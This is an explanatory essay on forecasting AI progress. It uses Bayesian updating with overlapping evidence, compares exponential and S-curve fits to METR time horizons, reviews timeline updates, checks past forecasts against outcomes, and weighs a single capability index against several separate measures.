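A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine different kinds of evidence. For each result, the forecaster estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The forecaster then multiplies the current odds of the claim by this ratio to get the new odds.

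An insurer wants to know whether a system meets its 88% threshold. About one in four similar systems has met it, so the starting odds are 1:3. The system does well on benchmark A, as do 90% of adequate systems and 30% of inadequate ones, so this result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It also does well on benchmark B, which would have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. But the two benchmarks use similar questions, so their results overlap. Among systems that do well on A, 91% of the adequate ones and 70% of the inadequate ones also do well on B, so the second result has a ratio of only 1.3. The system then does badly in a small field trial. 20% of adequate systems and 50% of inadequate ones would do that badly, so this result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4.

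| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is good enough | Probability if A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any results | – | 25% | 25% |
| Benchmark A | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Benchmark B | 1.3 (3 if independent) | 57% | 75% |
| Field trial | 0.4 | 34% | 55% |

Treating the benchmarks as independent raises the final probability from 34% to 55%. If a wrong approval would cost the insurer as much as a wrong rejection, it should approve the system only if the probability is above 50%, so the double counting would lead it to approve a system it should reject.

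The insurer could be wrong about how much the benchmarks overlap. If B added nothing to A, the final probability would be 29%. A more thorough trial would make the overlap matter less. If an equally bad result had a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the probability would be 12% with the overlap and 23% without it, so the insurer would reject the system either way.

The example assumes that the trial and the benchmarks measure progress towards the same threshold. When two measures differ by far more than their error bars can explain, they may be measuring different things, in which case it makes no sense to average them. For example, the geometric mean of METR's 40 hours and the roughly two hours implied by OpenAI's internal success rates is about nine hours, which describes neither METR's tasks nor OpenAI's requests. A forecaster should first decide which kind of task the question is about.

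### A procedure

The same reasoning works for forecasts about future systems:

1. State the threshold and add a date, as in "By December 2027, an AI system on sale to insurers will settle at least 88% of 500 new windscreen claims correctly without help."
2. Ask what each measure would show if the claim were false. Leading models would probably keep gaining ECI points even if none of them could settle claims well, so another rise is weak evidence. A test on last year's claims would be more likely to expose an inadequate system.
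3. Group the measures by shared source. Three benchmarks that use the same public questions, scaffold or AI judge belong together, and the forecaster should estimate one likelihood ratio for the whole group.
4. Give the most weight to measures that are closest to the intended use. In a Bayesian calculation, a measure's weight is how far its likelihood ratio is from 1, so closeness should affect that ratio and not earn the measure a further bonus.
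5. Write down beforehand which result would change the forecast, and by how much. Otherwise it is easy to dismiss a bad trial as unrepresentative, or to treat a good one as decisive.

Costa recommends that forecasters also explain how they handled missing data and fix in advance how they will test the forecast against later results.

### How much depends on the choice of trend

The fifth step is hardest when two theories give the same account of the past. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted an exponential to much the same kind of data and put any inflection far in the future.

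The S-curve fitted much better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison was unfair. The S-curve has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimised errors in their logarithms. An error of 20 minutes on a three-hour horizon counts heavily in Ge and colleagues' method but very little in METR's. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the fits aren't directly comparable and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

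Later models have ruled out that particular curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling must be below about four and a half hours. Version 1.1 gives GPT-5 a longer horizon, which would raise that limit to about seven hours, but even the low end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is higher, at 8.5 hours.

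Ge and colleagues also proposed a harder-to-test theory, in which a model's capability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Growth looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the last one levels off. Their fit put the inflection for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and its predictions diverged from METR's exponential in about July 2026. The latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, fits the exponential better so far. But the theory allows growth to continue whenever a new breakthrough arrives, so past growth can't rule out a later plateau.

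Other analysts have fitted trends whose growth rate changes over time. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* compared several trends using a score that penalises complexity, and those with a change in growth rate did better than a single exponential. *METR Time Horizons* considers three scenarios, in which the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, doubles every seven months, or slows from the first rate to the second. It predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November measurements don't show a slowdown yet.

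If the best models now have a horizon of 40 hours, the fast and slow trends soon lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | about 430 hours | about 4,600 hours |
| 7 months | about 130 hours | about 430 hours |

A working month is about 167 hours, so after two years the slower trend predicts less than three months of work and the faster one predicts more than two years. But for some time, a single new measurement may not show which trend is right. After seven months the trends predict 80 and 160 hours, and if measurements can be wrong by a factor of two either way, a result of 110 hours fits both. The two ranges would stop overlapping only after about 14 months, when the predictions are 160 and 640 hours.

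Results also depend on the success rate a forecaster tracks. A comment on the same post points out that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon seemed to jump ahead of the trend, while its 80% horizon lay almost exactly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2.

A forecast can also assume that doublings of the time horizon speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for this, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", and changing it can move the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. METR notes that there is little data for choosing its value. For example, going from a horizon of four hours to about two working years takes ten doublings. If the first takes 3.6 months and the rest take just as long, all ten take three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about two years, and if each takes 10% more, nearly five. A few months of data can't distinguish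 between these patterns.

A simpler model still needs such assumptions. In February 2026, METR published Kwa's version, which has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This date isn't directly comparable with the one for the Automated Coder, which is a different milestone.

### A forecast that moved on one report

The AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons by August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need or how fast the doublings will speed up. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

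In November the group changed its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They use the term for the stage at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason for the change, and calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

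They support the date with several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
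| A simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or other information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An error in the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would shift several dates together. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the six provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. A similar finding from another company would add much more than a seventh way of extending the same data. So far, Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up.

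The group's earlier model is another reason for caution. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. A surprise that large may mean the model was wrong, but it may also mean the new estimate is too high. Suppose an estimate like METR's is four times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. A prior probability of 4% then rises only to 14%. A forecaster who already distrusted the model and started from 20% would reach 50%. The February 2027 date doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it is based on the assumption that the 1.7-fold estimate is correct.

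Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions, and they call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary. The dates also depend on rapid progress continuing. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had no confidence in that conclusion.

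Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasters should have shortened their timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. The criticism is fair if those statements were good evidence. But an outside team's reading of a company's data is more reliable than the company's description of its own progress, so METR's report did justify some change. A forecaster should not, however, count the report again each time a new method reuses it.

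### How past forecasts turned out

In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines four AI outcomes that were known by then: scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

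Across all 38 questions with known answers, including some on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI and many expecting rapid progress. We can compare their medians with a statistical forecast that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made for January 2026:

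| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began, including OpenAI's o3 | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
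| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On all five benchmarks, the survey median was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. The statistical forecast did badly on RE-Bench. It assumed a simple scaffold there and did not allow for models that use more computing power on each answer, so it was forecasting a weaker system than the one that set the record.

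Both forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, because earlier estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks, which makes it more plausible that they did. A trend can't continue past a benchmark's real ceiling, so a forecaster who knew about the faults would have expected less than 88%.

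Five good forecasts also count for less than five independent successes. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, so a forecaster who correctly guessed how fast AI would improve in general would do well on most of them.

The same people predicted effects outside benchmarks less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. A question about AI's powers of persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. Anyone who defines a threshold by a company's rating should say what happens if the company changes its rating system.

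AI models can make such forecasts too. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had models predict benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests. GPT-5 was considerably better than chance at predicting which of two scores would be higher, especially when the gap was large, but predicting the scores themselves remained difficult. Testers could use such predictions to choose which benchmark to run first, but not to determine whether a system will reach 88%.

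### One index or several measures

Pimpale and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for using a single index. Their index was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, about 80% of it according to earlier work. They tested forecasting methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. Predictions from release date alone had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. When they predicted the index from the date, and then the benchmark score from the index, the error fell to 8.2 points.

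An index can help because it is less affected by one benchmark's noise and can draw on many more scores than any single test, but not every index helps. Predicting through Elo ratings, which come from users' preferences between two models' answers, reduced the error to 9.5 points when the forecast was based on the release date, but raised it from 11.9 points to 19.7 when the forecast was based on training compute. These figures are noisy because few models in the test counted as leading ones.

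Costa argues for a set of separate measures rather than an average of everything in a single "AGI score". The audit's review of research identifies 16 kinds of measurement, including computing costs, reliability, safety, users' preferences and results in real workplaces. A model can improve on some of these and get worse on others. If a new model is 10% more capable but reveals private data twice as often, an average of the two changes doesn't help a hospital, which has a separate limit for each.

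Separate measures can also show that progress is uneven. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours alarmed many people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that the model was not far from the existing trend on the ECI, which covers a broader range of tasks than METR's software suite. A software company had good reason to pay attention to the jump, more than someone forecasting AI's general abilities did.

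A forecaster with 16 measures to choose from can nearly always find one that supports a conclusion they already favour, and many of the measures have too few results to show a trend. An index with fixed rules leaves less room for such choices, though its makers still choose what to include.

An index is therefore most useful for judging how fast AI is improving in general, or how a new model with only a few scores is likely to compare with older ones. Separate measures are better for deciding whether a system is good enough, because that depends on particular tasks and errors. A forecaster can use both by taking a starting probability from the index and updating it with the results of a trial on the actual work. The forecaster should not then count the benchmarks that went into the index a second time. If a model's high programming score has already raised its ECI, the same score is not a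 separate reason to expect it to write good software.
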